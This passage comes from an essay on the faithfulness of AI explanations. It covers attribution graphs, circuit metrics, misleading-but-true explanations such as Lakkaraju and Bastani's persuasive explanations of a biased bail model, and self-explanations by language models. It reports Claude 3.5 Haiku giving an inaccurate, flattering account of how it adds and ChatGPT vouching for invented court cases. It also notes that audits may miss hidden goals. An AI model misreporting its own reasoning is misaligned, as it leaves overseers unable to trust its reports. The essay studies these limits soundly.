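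All these scores describe the substitute. To see how well it predicts the model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the 18-layer model on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' estimates of influence had a correlation of 0.72 with the real effects, which is good but far from exact. In a broader test, they disturbed the substitute and the model in the same way. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains. They may also be less accurate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the error of the 18-layer model's.

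### Replications by other groups

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs, which made it easier for outside researchers to test the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint report on the results from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. The groups reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. Their graphs generally made sense, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. In many cases, there were so many error nodes that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

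The Dallas finding has held up particularly well. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that analyses of Claude 3.5 Haiku and of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, show very similar two-step circuits. The Llama analysis used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, so the two-step route is unlikely to be a product of Anthropic's tool.

Replications have had less success extending a graph beyond its own prompt. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the AI company Goodfire, examines a partly understood task in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The most influential feature for the answer "18" seemed to represent "greater than", because in ordinary text it was active just before the larger years in a list. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the feature favoured numbers above about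 60 whatever that year was, so it would support 62 even for a war that began in 1790. The label "greater than" therefore fits the prompt about 1711 but not the general task. Goodfire suggests that the feature may behave differently in combination with others.

Addition shows a similar limit. Attribution graphs contain features for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using a form of trigonometry. The graphs do not seem to recover this structure because transcoder training preserves information but not geometry, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath explain in their report. They compare the graphs to execution traces, which record one run of a program. A trace of 57 + 39 can be accurate without showing the general rule for *x* + *y*.

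The same report shows why matched outputs can be a misleading measure of explanation. Researchers trained a substitute for GPT-2 further, which brought its outputs closer to the original's as intended, but its replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Sufficiency, completeness and minimality

Attribution graphs follow older research on circuits that perform a whole task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task that Makelov and colleagues later used, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang's team found a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted those heads into seven classes.

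Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, which later work has adopted with some changes. A circuit is sufficient if it still performs the task when researchers disable the rest of the model. Papers usually call this "faithfulness", in a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg's. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing unnecessary. The entire model is always sufficient and complete, so the third criterion is needed to rule it out. Wang and colleagues found support for their circuit on all three criteria, but also signs of remaining gaps.

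To put numbers on these ideas, researchers often use the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. Let *m*(model) be the average margin of the intact model, *m*(circuit) the margin when only the circuit works, *m*(rest) the margin when everything except the circuit works, and *m*(nothing) the margin when researchers have disabled both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses these two scores:

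sufficiency = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

remainder = (*m*(rest) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

A perfect circuit has a sufficiency of 1 and a remainder of 0. (The paper calls the second score "completeness", although a complete circuit gets 0.)

A hypothetical model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a margin of 4.0, and by 0 when everything is disabled. When researchers remove one circuit and leave the rest, a second route takes over and the margin falls only to 3.0, which is 75% of the original. The circuit still looks like a nearly full explanation when tested on its own, because it produces a margin of 3.5, giving it a sufficiency of 3.5/4.0, or 0.875.

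It is true of the imaginary model that this circuit can produce the answer almost unaided, but false that the model would fail without it. The numbers don't show whether the circuit contributes most to the answer when nobody interferes with the model. The second route may be inactive until the circuit fails, or both routes may always be active, with either one almost enough on its own. Researchers would have to examine the second route in the intact model to find out.

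Something like this seems to happen in real models. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all attention heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". They needed fewer than half as many when they also prevented the other heads from adjusting. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to the name, a later one compensates.

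Backup routes are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by disabling random parts of the circuit and checking whether the circuit and the whole model responded alike. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead removes the whole circuit, citing earlier warnings that too few random samples can give unreliable results. Searching for a minimal circuit can make backups even easier to miss. Disabling a backup has little effect while the main route works, so a researcher who discards every part that seems unnecessary will tend to discard the backup too.

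The scores also depend on how researchers disable parts of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers must make, including whether to disable whole components or only the connections between them, and what to put in place of the original activations. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all six choices the same way.

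These choices affect what the circuit has to do. If researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with zeros, the circuit must handle everything, including grammar. If they use activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names, much of the grammatical information remains, and the circuit only has to work out which name to give. A circuit could do well at this narrower task and badly at the wider one. Miller and colleagues found that small, seemingly reasonable changes in method often changed scores significantly, so a sufficiency score means little unless researchers report how they obtained it.

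The required score matters as much as the method. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) gave GPT-2 Small some further training, then measured how many of its 32,491 connections a circuit needs for the same task. Recovering 85% of the margin took about 1,000 connections, 90% took about 4,000, and 95% took about 16,000, roughly half the network. A diagram of the 85% circuit would be far easier to read, but it would omit most of the connections needed for the last few points.

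Researchers do not always explain even that much. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which the circuits the researchers interpreted had a sufficiency of only 0.21. The circuits also depended on uninterpreted error nodes, and removing some of these severely disrupted the model.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

If explanations have gaps like these, perhaps people should not rely on them at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defends this view for decisions about such matters as parole and medical treatment. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

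1. An explanation that is simpler than the model must disagree with it somewhere. If it never did, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. The user cannot tell where the explanation disagrees with the model.
3. Therefore, the user cannot trust the explanation in any particular case, and so cannot trust the model either.

For example, if explanations match the model 90% of the time, a tenth of them are wrong, and a judge does not know whether the explanation for a particular defendant is one of the wrong ones.

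Rudin means explanations that are separate, simpler models, supposed to reproduce most of the original's outputs. Such a substitute gives an answer for every input, so unless it is equivalent to the original, some of its answers must be wrong. A simple substitute can be equivalent, as "the network returns whatever number it receives" was for the three-unit network, but then, as Rudin says, nobody needs the original.

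A limited causal claim is different because it does not give an answer for every input. "On this prompt, replacing the 'Texas' features with 'California' features changes the answer to 'Sacramento'" is much simpler than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is accurate for that prompt and makes no prediction about others. The first premise therefore does not hold for such claims, though it applies again if someone treats the claim as a general account of how the model finds capitals.

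Whether users can tell where an explanation is wrong depends on what they can check. If the bank's auditors have both the language model and a simpler substitute, they can run both on Ruth's file and see whether the decisions match. A loan officer who sees only a one-sentence explanation cannot do this. Even if the decisions match, the auditors would not know whether the two models reached them for the same reasons.

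Rudin gives an example of two models that produce similar outputs for different reasons. Suppose a system predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. In American data, both are correlated with race, so a simple model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Its explanation would be "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original system never used race. Comparing outputs would not expose this error, so the second premise is much stronger for claims about causes than for claims about outputs. Error nodes help somewhat, because they show where a graph has gaps.

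The conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Giving one in ten defendants a false reason for being refused parole would be unacceptable. But an engineer choosing which experiment to run next can make good use of an explanation that is right nine times out of ten, since the experiment will probably reveal the mistake. People can also have grounds to trust a model's answers, such as a long record of tested results, without trusting any explanation of them.

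Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly. Three simple rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use and that requires more than 130 inputs. The bank in Ruth's case should take this advice, because it can apply its 40% limit with one line of code instead of a language model. But nobody has simple rules that can write a couplet or answer an open-ended question, so for those tasks the choice is between a partial explanation and none.

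### Simplification and understanding

Some philosophers of science would also dispute that a simplified explanation is defective. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), calls such devices felicitous falsehoods, because they help people see a real relationship, in this case between pressure, volume and temperature. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that most phenomena have many causes at once, so scientists have to ignore or misdescribe some of them to bring out the pattern that interests them.

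Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) applies this view to AI. Critics often object that substitute models work differently from the original and so offer rationalisations, not explanations. Fleisher replies that idealised scientific models also misrepresent what they describe but still provide genuine understanding. On this view, freezing the attention patterns is no worse in principle than ignoring the size of a molecule.

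Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021) that the reasons in an after-the-fact explanation need not be the ones that produced the prediction. A doctor who reads them may gain only a false impression of understanding the system.

Both sides can point to real cases, and the cases differ largely in whether anyone knows where the simplification fails. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, and they know why. Frozen attention is fairly similar, because researchers can expect it to fail when the important step is choosing which word to draw on, as in the multiple-choice question. Error nodes are less like an idealisation. Researchers can see how much influence the nodes have, but not what information they carry, so they cannot say what the graph leaves out.

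The purpose of the explanation matters too. The substitute that uses race could help someone who wants to know which groups the re-arrest system rates as risky, but it is wrong about which facts the system uses, even if we call it an idealisation. Rudin proposes calling such substitutes "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

### When an omission is harmless

These cases suggest that leaving something out is harmless for a given purpose if adding it would not change the reader's answer to any question that purpose involves.

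In the version of Ruth's case where both her debts and her postcode affect the decision, the bank's explanation mentions only her debts. This omission is harmless if Ruth wants to know whether she would get the loan with smaller debts, because the answer is yes with or without the postcode. But it would mislead auditors who want to know whether the bank treats all applicants alike, because including the postcode changes the answer from yes to no.

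The same applies to circuits. Someone asking how the imaginary model could produce "Mary" loses little by not knowing about the second route. But an engineer who plans to remove the behaviour by deleting the circuit needs to know about the second route, because the model would still use it to answer "Mary".

This also suggests testing an explanation by keeping what it mentions fixed and varying the rest. The auditors could leave Ruth's debts and income alone and change her postcode, or restate her weekly wage as a monthly one. Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient in a similar way, by replacing everything outside it with activations from other prompts. The test works even if nobody can interpret the missing part, as with error nodes. But it covers only the changes someone thought to try, and it cannot reveal a backup route unless researchers also disable the main one.

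For some purposes, almost any omission could be harmful. An auditor looking for a hidden goal in a model needs to know about exactly the parts that might be missing from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find such a problem with their methods would be only very modest evidence against the model being dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed it.

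## True explanations that leave readers with false beliefs

Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know, so a test for misleading explanations has to start from a set of questions. Suppose researchers write some questions about a model, divide similar readers at random into two groups, and show the explanation to only one group. They then ask both groups the same questions. An explanation whose statements are all true misleads these readers on these questions if

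*A*(with the explanation) < *A*(without it),

where *A* is a group's average score. A suitable scoring rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

A test that scores wrong answers the same as "I don't know" can miss false beliefs that an explanation creates. In the version of Ruth's case where both her debts and her postcode affect the decision, someone might ask the loan officer whether the model would decline an applicant across town whose debts also take up 46% of income. Before reading the explanation, she would say she didn't know. Afterwards she would say yes, which is wrong. If researchers gave both answers 0, her score wouldn't change.

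The verdict applies only to the questions asked, because the same explanation could improve her answers to other questions, such as whether Ruth would get the loan with smaller debts.

An explanation that misleads in this sense contains only true statements but leaves readers with false beliefs. Incompleteness alone doesn't make an explanation misleading, because readers may do just as well or better with an incomplete one. Deception, unlike misleading, requires intent. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* roughly defines it as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. If the bank leaves out the postcode to hide it from Ruth, the bank is trying to deceive her. If nobody at the bank knows about the postcode, the explanation misleads her just as much without anyone deceiving her.

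### What a true statement can suggest

The philosopher H. P. Grice studied how people convey things they do not say. In one example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher has not written that the student is bad at philosophy, but any reader will conclude this. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature.

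The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry sets out Paul Grice's theory. Listeners assume that speakers are cooperating by being truthful, relevant and clear, and by giving as much information as the conversation requires. If a teacher's recommendation letter doesn't mention the student's ability in philosophy, readers infer that the teacher had nothing good to report about it, because a cooperative teacher would have reported it.

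A true statement can imply something false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. By the traditional definition, Mary has not lied, because a liar must state something she believes to be false.

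*Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (2012), by the philosopher Jennifer Saul, examines the same distinction. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of her examples is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is no improper relationship". This was true if the relationship had already ended, but it suggested that there had never been one.

Mary wanted John to believe something false, but people can also mislead by accident. Someone who says "some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, even if he doesn't realise it.

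Grice's ideas apply fairly well to explanations. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes Hilton's argument that explanations are conversations and so should follow Grice's rules. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the rules to design test questions about language models, matching each type of question to one or more rules.

Strictly speaking, an implicature is something a speaker means. A coloured word or a diagram of features does not mean anything in that way, and it is debatable whether a language model does. The test above still applies because it measures only what readers conclude.

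### Taking the listed reasons for all the reasons

The bank's explanation to Ruth mentioned only her debts. A reader who expects the bank to give all the information she needs will assume that it would have mentioned any other important factor, and so conclude that only debt mattered.

Readers do not always infer that an omitted claim is false, and Grice's rules do not predict when they will, a problem critics call overgeneration. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, but not that fewer than several do, even though "several" would also have been more informative than "some." Researchers therefore have to ask readers what they have inferred.

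A listener may also take an omission as a sign that the speaker doesn't know more. In another of Grice's examples, someone asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France," and concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town. A loan officer who read the bank's explanation this way would think that the bank had found one reason and might have missed others, so she would be more careful about applicants across town. Whether the omission misleads her depends on how much she thinks the bank knows about its model.

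### Harmless stand-ins for a prohibited factor

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while citing the wrong factor. Suppose the bank forbids its model to use postcodes, but the model in fact declines everyone on the east side of town and approves everyone on the west side. East-side applicants usually have larger debts:

| Applicants | Debts above 40% of income | Debts at or below 40% |
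|---|---|---|
| East side (all declined) | 480 | 20 |
| West side (all approved) | 20 | 480 |

The bank tells an auditor: "The model declined 96% of applicants above the 40% limit and approved 96% of the rest." Both figures are correct, since 480 is 96% of 500. It would be false to claim that the model declined people *because* of their debts, but the bank did not claim that.

An auditor who knows only that the model declines half of all applicants has to guess, so her average score is about 0. With the bank's statement, she predicts each decision from the applicant's debts. She is right for 960 of the 1,000 applicants and wrong for the other 40, so her average score rises to 0.92. By this measure, the explanation is very helpful.

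But on the 40 applicants whose debts and address point to different decisions, she is wrong every time and scores −1. The explanation misleads her on exactly the cases that would reveal that the model uses postcodes. A random sample of 50 applications would contain only about two of them.

If every applicant above the limit lived on the east side and everyone else lived on the west, the bank's rule would match all 1,000 decisions, and an auditor could not find the problem by checking existing applications. The auditor would have to change the postcode on an application while keeping the debts the same.

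*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that a true explanation can leave readers with false beliefs. In its example, a model outputs 1 whenever a prohibited quantity *x*₂ is at least 0. A permitted quantity *x*₁ always equals *x*₂, so the explanation "the output is 1 whenever *x*₁ is at least 0" matches the model's outputs perfectly without mentioning that the model uses *x*₂.

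They also derive a condition for less perfect cases, assuming that readers trust a model when its explanation contains the factors they want, omits those they object to, and agrees with the model often enough. An explanation that wins their trust in an untrustworthy model exists whenever

*e* + 2*r* + *a* ≤ *t*.

Here *e* is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model being explained, and *r* is how often the best acceptable model (one without the prohibited factors) disagrees with that model. The extra disagreement from also keeping those factors out of an explanation of the acceptable model is *a*, and *t* is the most disagreement readers will accept. If *e* and *a* are 1% and *r* is 2%, the total is 6%, so readers who accept up to 10% disagreement could be misled. *r* is small when the permitted factors reveal the prohibited one, as a postcode can reveal race.

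Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the idea on 47 American law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first showed the students 37 facts that courts had recorded about defendants and asked which a model should use and which it should ignore. The students most clearly wanted the model to ignore race and gender. The facts they most wanted it to use were previous jail time and missed court dates.

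The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted. One of its rules classified an African American man who did not pay rent as risky. Because the model was a short list of rules, the researchers could show it to people directly. They gave each of 41 students either these rules or one of three explanations they had produced of the model, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

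| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the much larger gap between the groups that saw race and gender and those that did not. The students' written reasons also centred on whether race and gender appeared.

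Lakkaraju and Bastani's study does not quite meet the test for misleadingness. No group judged the model without an explanation, so we don't know how many participants would have trusted it anyway. The explanations also disagreed with the model on 1% to 3% of cases, so their rules were not strictly true. Under Lakkaraju and Bastani's own definition, an explanation is misleading if the reader makes the wrong decision about whether to trust the model.

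The researchers also set out to mislead. Their program excluded any rule that mentioned race or gender and favoured rules that used the factors the students wanted. The experiment therefore shows that such explanations are possible and persuasive, but it doesn't show that ordinary methods often produce them. Still, a company that removed race from its explanations out of caution could get a similar result without meaning to deceive anyone.

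### Intentions and importance in highlighted words

Some systems explain their decisions by highlighting words in a text, and are built so that these highlights must be faithful in one respect. A selector picks the words, and a predictor makes a decision after seeing only those words, so the other words cannot have influenced the predictor directly. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows why this design guarantees less than it seems to.

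In a hypothetical example, a system classifies this film review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system has a selector, which chooses words to highlight, and a predictor, which classifies the review from those words alone. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the decision to positive. But the selector was trained on highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country as their reason. It therefore uses "Iran" to classify the review as negative, then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight correctly shows the predictor's input, but a reader will wrongly conclude that "disappointed" determined the classification.

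A selector could also signal its decision through the pattern of its highlights, for example by highlighting the start of a text for one answer and the end for another. To check for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to infer three systems' decisions from the highlight patterns without the words. On news articles with four possible topics, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time, the network was right 35% to 42% of the time. The patterns therefore carried information about the decisions, but this does not prove that the predictors used it.

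Readers form false beliefs because they assume the highlighted words were chosen for a purpose. Some take them as a summary that the system made before deciding, and infer that nothing else in the text mattered. Others take them as evidence for a decision already made, which implies nothing about the other words. Neither interpretation is guaranteed to be correct when a separate component selects the words, because that component may already have made the decision.

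Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order. The model decides from the whole text, a selector then picks words to highlight, and the system checks that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. The highlighted words are then real evidence for the decision. This might not help with the film review, though. If "disappointed" alone also produced a negative decision, it would pass the check, and the reader would still not learn about "Iran". The researchers illustrated their method on news articles but did not test it with readers.

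People can misjudge even how strong a highlight is. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short sentences from reviews, with words in different shades of red. A stronger red meant the word was more important to the model. The researchers chose the shades at random, and participants rated the importance of one word in each sentence from 1 to 7.

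The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences and emotionally strong words got higher ratings too, and ratings drifted upwards over the session. A word's position in the sentence made no difference in this study, but it did in a second one with 25 German speakers. One participant gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they could not see why a full stop would matter.

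Word length affected ratings in both of these studies. It also affected them in a third study, which used a standard method to compute the shades for some sentences instead of choosing them at random. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effect again with Wikipedia texts.

Schuff and colleagues tried two other displays. Bar charts, which gave every word the same drawing area, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected errors removed the drift over the session, but word length then distorted the ratings in a different way. Most of the other effects remained with both displays.

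These distortions do not show that the highlights mislead in the test's sense, because no group rated the words without colours. Since the shade mattered most, readers probably judged importance better with the colours than they would have without them.

### Names that suggest more than anyone tested

Neural module networks answer a question by assembling small, named components. A diagram of the components shows the exact order of the computation. Subramanian and colleagues still called such diagrams unfaithful when a component did not behave as its name implied. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the problem to the gap between what the components do and what their names lead people to expect.

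The names of features in a language model can create the same gap. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active on passages about lying, fraud and spying, and name it "deception". They later notice that it is active while the model answers a customer. Readers could take the name to support any of three claims, which need different evidence:

- The feature is active on text about deception. Researchers can check this by collecting passages.
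- Switching the feature on makes the model write deceptive text. This requires an intervention.
- The feature is active when the model itself is deceiving someone. This requires cases where researchers know from other evidence whether the model was being deceptive.

Finding that a feature is active on most deceptive replies is weak evidence that a reply is deceptive whenever the feature is active. Suppose that 10 of a model's 10,000 replies are deceptive and that the feature is active on 9 of them. It is also active on 200 honest replies that discuss fraud or summarise crime novels. Only 9 of the 209 replies on which the feature is active, or about 4%, are deceptive, so a reader who took the feature as a sign of deception would be wrong about the other 96%.

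Nobody in this example has stated anything false, because a name is not a statement. But the name "text about lying" would be less likely to mislead readers than "deception" because it describes what the researchers tested.

People also attribute beliefs to a model based on its behaviour alone. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if a translation model always uses masculine forms for "doctor", users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although the model has no explicit system of beliefs.

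### From the model to the world

Suppose the bank has another model that predicts very accurately who will repay a loan, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on postcodes. A reader might wrongly conclude that moving across town would make Ruth more likely to repay. Perhaps the east side's main employer has closed, and the postcode only indicates who lost a job.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that explaining a model does not establish how the world works, however good the model and the explanation are. Researchers measure a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison checks whether the model reaches its predictions the way the world produces the outcomes, and more accurate predictions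 or a more detailed explanation would not show this either. Oh and Jin apply the argument to circuits inside a network as well as to highlighted inputs.

One reply is that a reliable model can justify beliefs about the world even if it works differently from the world. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions but not for claims about causes and mechanisms. The model has been right so often that the bank can reasonably predict that Ruth will repay.

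They also accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about how something might work. But researchers still need outside support, such as an established theory or an experiment, to tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the training data.

Oh and Jin believe that scientists already understand this in practice, and would not publish a claim about a mechanism based only on a model and its explanation. Business researchers seem less careful. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular methods for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction. In 42% of the papers, researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied.

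Ragodos and colleagues used simulated data with known effects to test conclusions drawn from explanation scores about how inputs affect an outcome. The scores often differed from the true effects, sometimes even in whether an input raised or lowered the outcome. This happened even when the true relationship was a simple sum of independent factors and the model predicted well.

SHAP scores can mislead readers partly because they are measured relative to an average. Suppose each year in a job adds 2 points to a credit score, the average applicant has worked for 10 years, and Ruth has worked for 7. If the model has learned this rule exactly, SHAP gives her employment a score of 2 × (7 − 10) = −6. That correctly describes how her employment history compares with the average, but a reader could take it to mean that longer employment lowers credit scores. Dividing −6 by the difference of −3 years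 recovers the true effect of +2 points per year. Because the reader has misunderstood the score itself, they could be wrong about the model as well as about the world.

Ragodos and colleagues found several ways to improve the match, including this division, but none removed the problem entirely. Like Oh and Jin, they recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

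### Whether the explanation or the reader is at fault

Readers may be partly to blame for the false beliefs they form from a true explanation. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Jonathan Adler finds in Kant the view that a liar is fully responsible for the hearer's false belief, but someone who merely misleads is only partly responsible, because rational people are responsible for their own inferences. The auditor could have noticed that the bank's 96% figures gave no reasons for the decisions.

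Saul rejects this argument by comparing two mugging victims. One stays in safe areas, while the other wanders through dangerous ones with a bulging wallet in view. The second victim's recklessness helped cause the crime, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer finds the comparison imperfect because a person can be mugged without doing anything but must form a belief to be misled.

For explanations of AI models, it seems more useful to ask who could have prevented the mistake. The auditor can rerun altered applications, and she has reason to be suspicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a prosecutor would be foolish to assume that a defendant is trying to be helpful. Asked whether he was at the bank on the day of the robbery, the defendant may reply that he took his mother to the hospital that day, hoping that the jury draws the wrong conclusion. An auditor should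 read a bank's account of its own model with similar care. Ruth cannot run any tests, so the bank has a greater duty not to mislead her.

Explainers also bear more responsibility for mistakes they can predict. One person who overrates long words may be careless, but people did so in all three of Schuff and colleagues' studies, so designers who colour words should expect it. When readers mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world, the fault is more often their own, because an accurate account of a model describes only the model. But a researcher who presents that account as a finding about hotel guests shares the blame.

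### Whether stating the omissions helps

Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding to what they said, as in "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do." The bank could likewise add, "The model also takes your postcode into account." *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends simplified explanations on similar grounds, as long as people stay aware of where and how the simplifications depart from the truth.

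The bail study suggests that adding specific information to an explanation helps, since few students trusted the model when its explanation included race and gender. In a follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

General warnings seem much less effective. Lakkaraju and Bastani told all the students in the main experiment that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, yet most of those whose explanations didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model. The experiment had no group without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect, but not nearly enough.

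Explainers can add a missing factor only if they know about it. A bank that has not discovered that postcodes affect its decisions can only give a general warning that the explanation may be incomplete. Researchers whose graphs contain error nodes are in a similar position. Adding a factor can also make the explanation look complete, so a reader who learns about debts and postcodes may assume there is no third factor.

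Adding information also does not help when the misunderstanding was not caused by an omission. The people who overrated long words had already seen the correct shading, and switching to a bar chart corrected the error.

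## What models say about their own decisions, and whether it flatters them

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer ask the chatbot. The reply is quick and easy to read, but it comes from the model whose behaviour is in question, so researchers need independent evidence of how the model reached its answer to check it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For simple addition, they have some. Researchers at Anthropic drew an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "36+59=" and found two routes that work in parallel:

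- A rough route estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- An exact route finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The exact route relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the model also uses outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal numbered from 1959, and the same "6 and 9" feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 and 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

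Yet when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carrying the 1, then adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The reply is correct as arithmetic but largely false as a report of what the model did. The model does use a stored fact about 6 and 9, but the graph shows it making an estimate instead of carrying a 1 and adding the tens column, as the reply claims. The graph doesn't cover the whole model, so some carrying could happen elsewhere. The reply also flatters the model by making it look more orderly and more human than it is. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a reader who believed the reply could be misled into trusting the model with ten-digit sums.

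The researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced correct sums. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and nothing in that process made its explanations describe how the model itself adds.

### Whether self-explanations explain anything

Some researchers conclude that self-explanations are not explanations at all. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a true account of how a model produced an output would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data behind it. The model cannot access any of these when it explains itself, so its explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe. Barez and colleagues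 are similarly sceptical of reasoning traces.

One of Sarkar's examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. It replied that the case was real and in the standard legal databases, but it had no better basis for this answer than for the original citations.

Sarkar is right that nothing guarantees a match between a self-explanation and the earlier computation, but the claim that a match is impossible goes too far. While a model writes its explanation, attention gives it access to the activations that produced the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, note that a model can recompute these activations exactly from the text. Information about how the model reached its answer is therefore available to it, but experiments are needed to show whether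 the model uses that information.

People also explain their choices without knowing what caused them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. In experiments on "choice blindness", Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People usually didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made. Some praised details that only the swapped face had.

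Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about such situations tended to guess the same reasons that participants gave. They concluded that people often infer their own reasons from common beliefs about what influences choices, much as an observer would. Researchers can make the same comparison for language models by testing whether a model explains its own decisions better than another model explains them.

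Human explanations are useful even though, as Sarkar points out, they rarely mention anything happening in the brain. Someone who says she took an umbrella because it looked like rain hasn't described a mechanism, but her explanation lets us predict that she would have left it at home under a clear sky. A model's explanation could likewise be accurate about which facts affected the decision, even if it is wrong about the computation.

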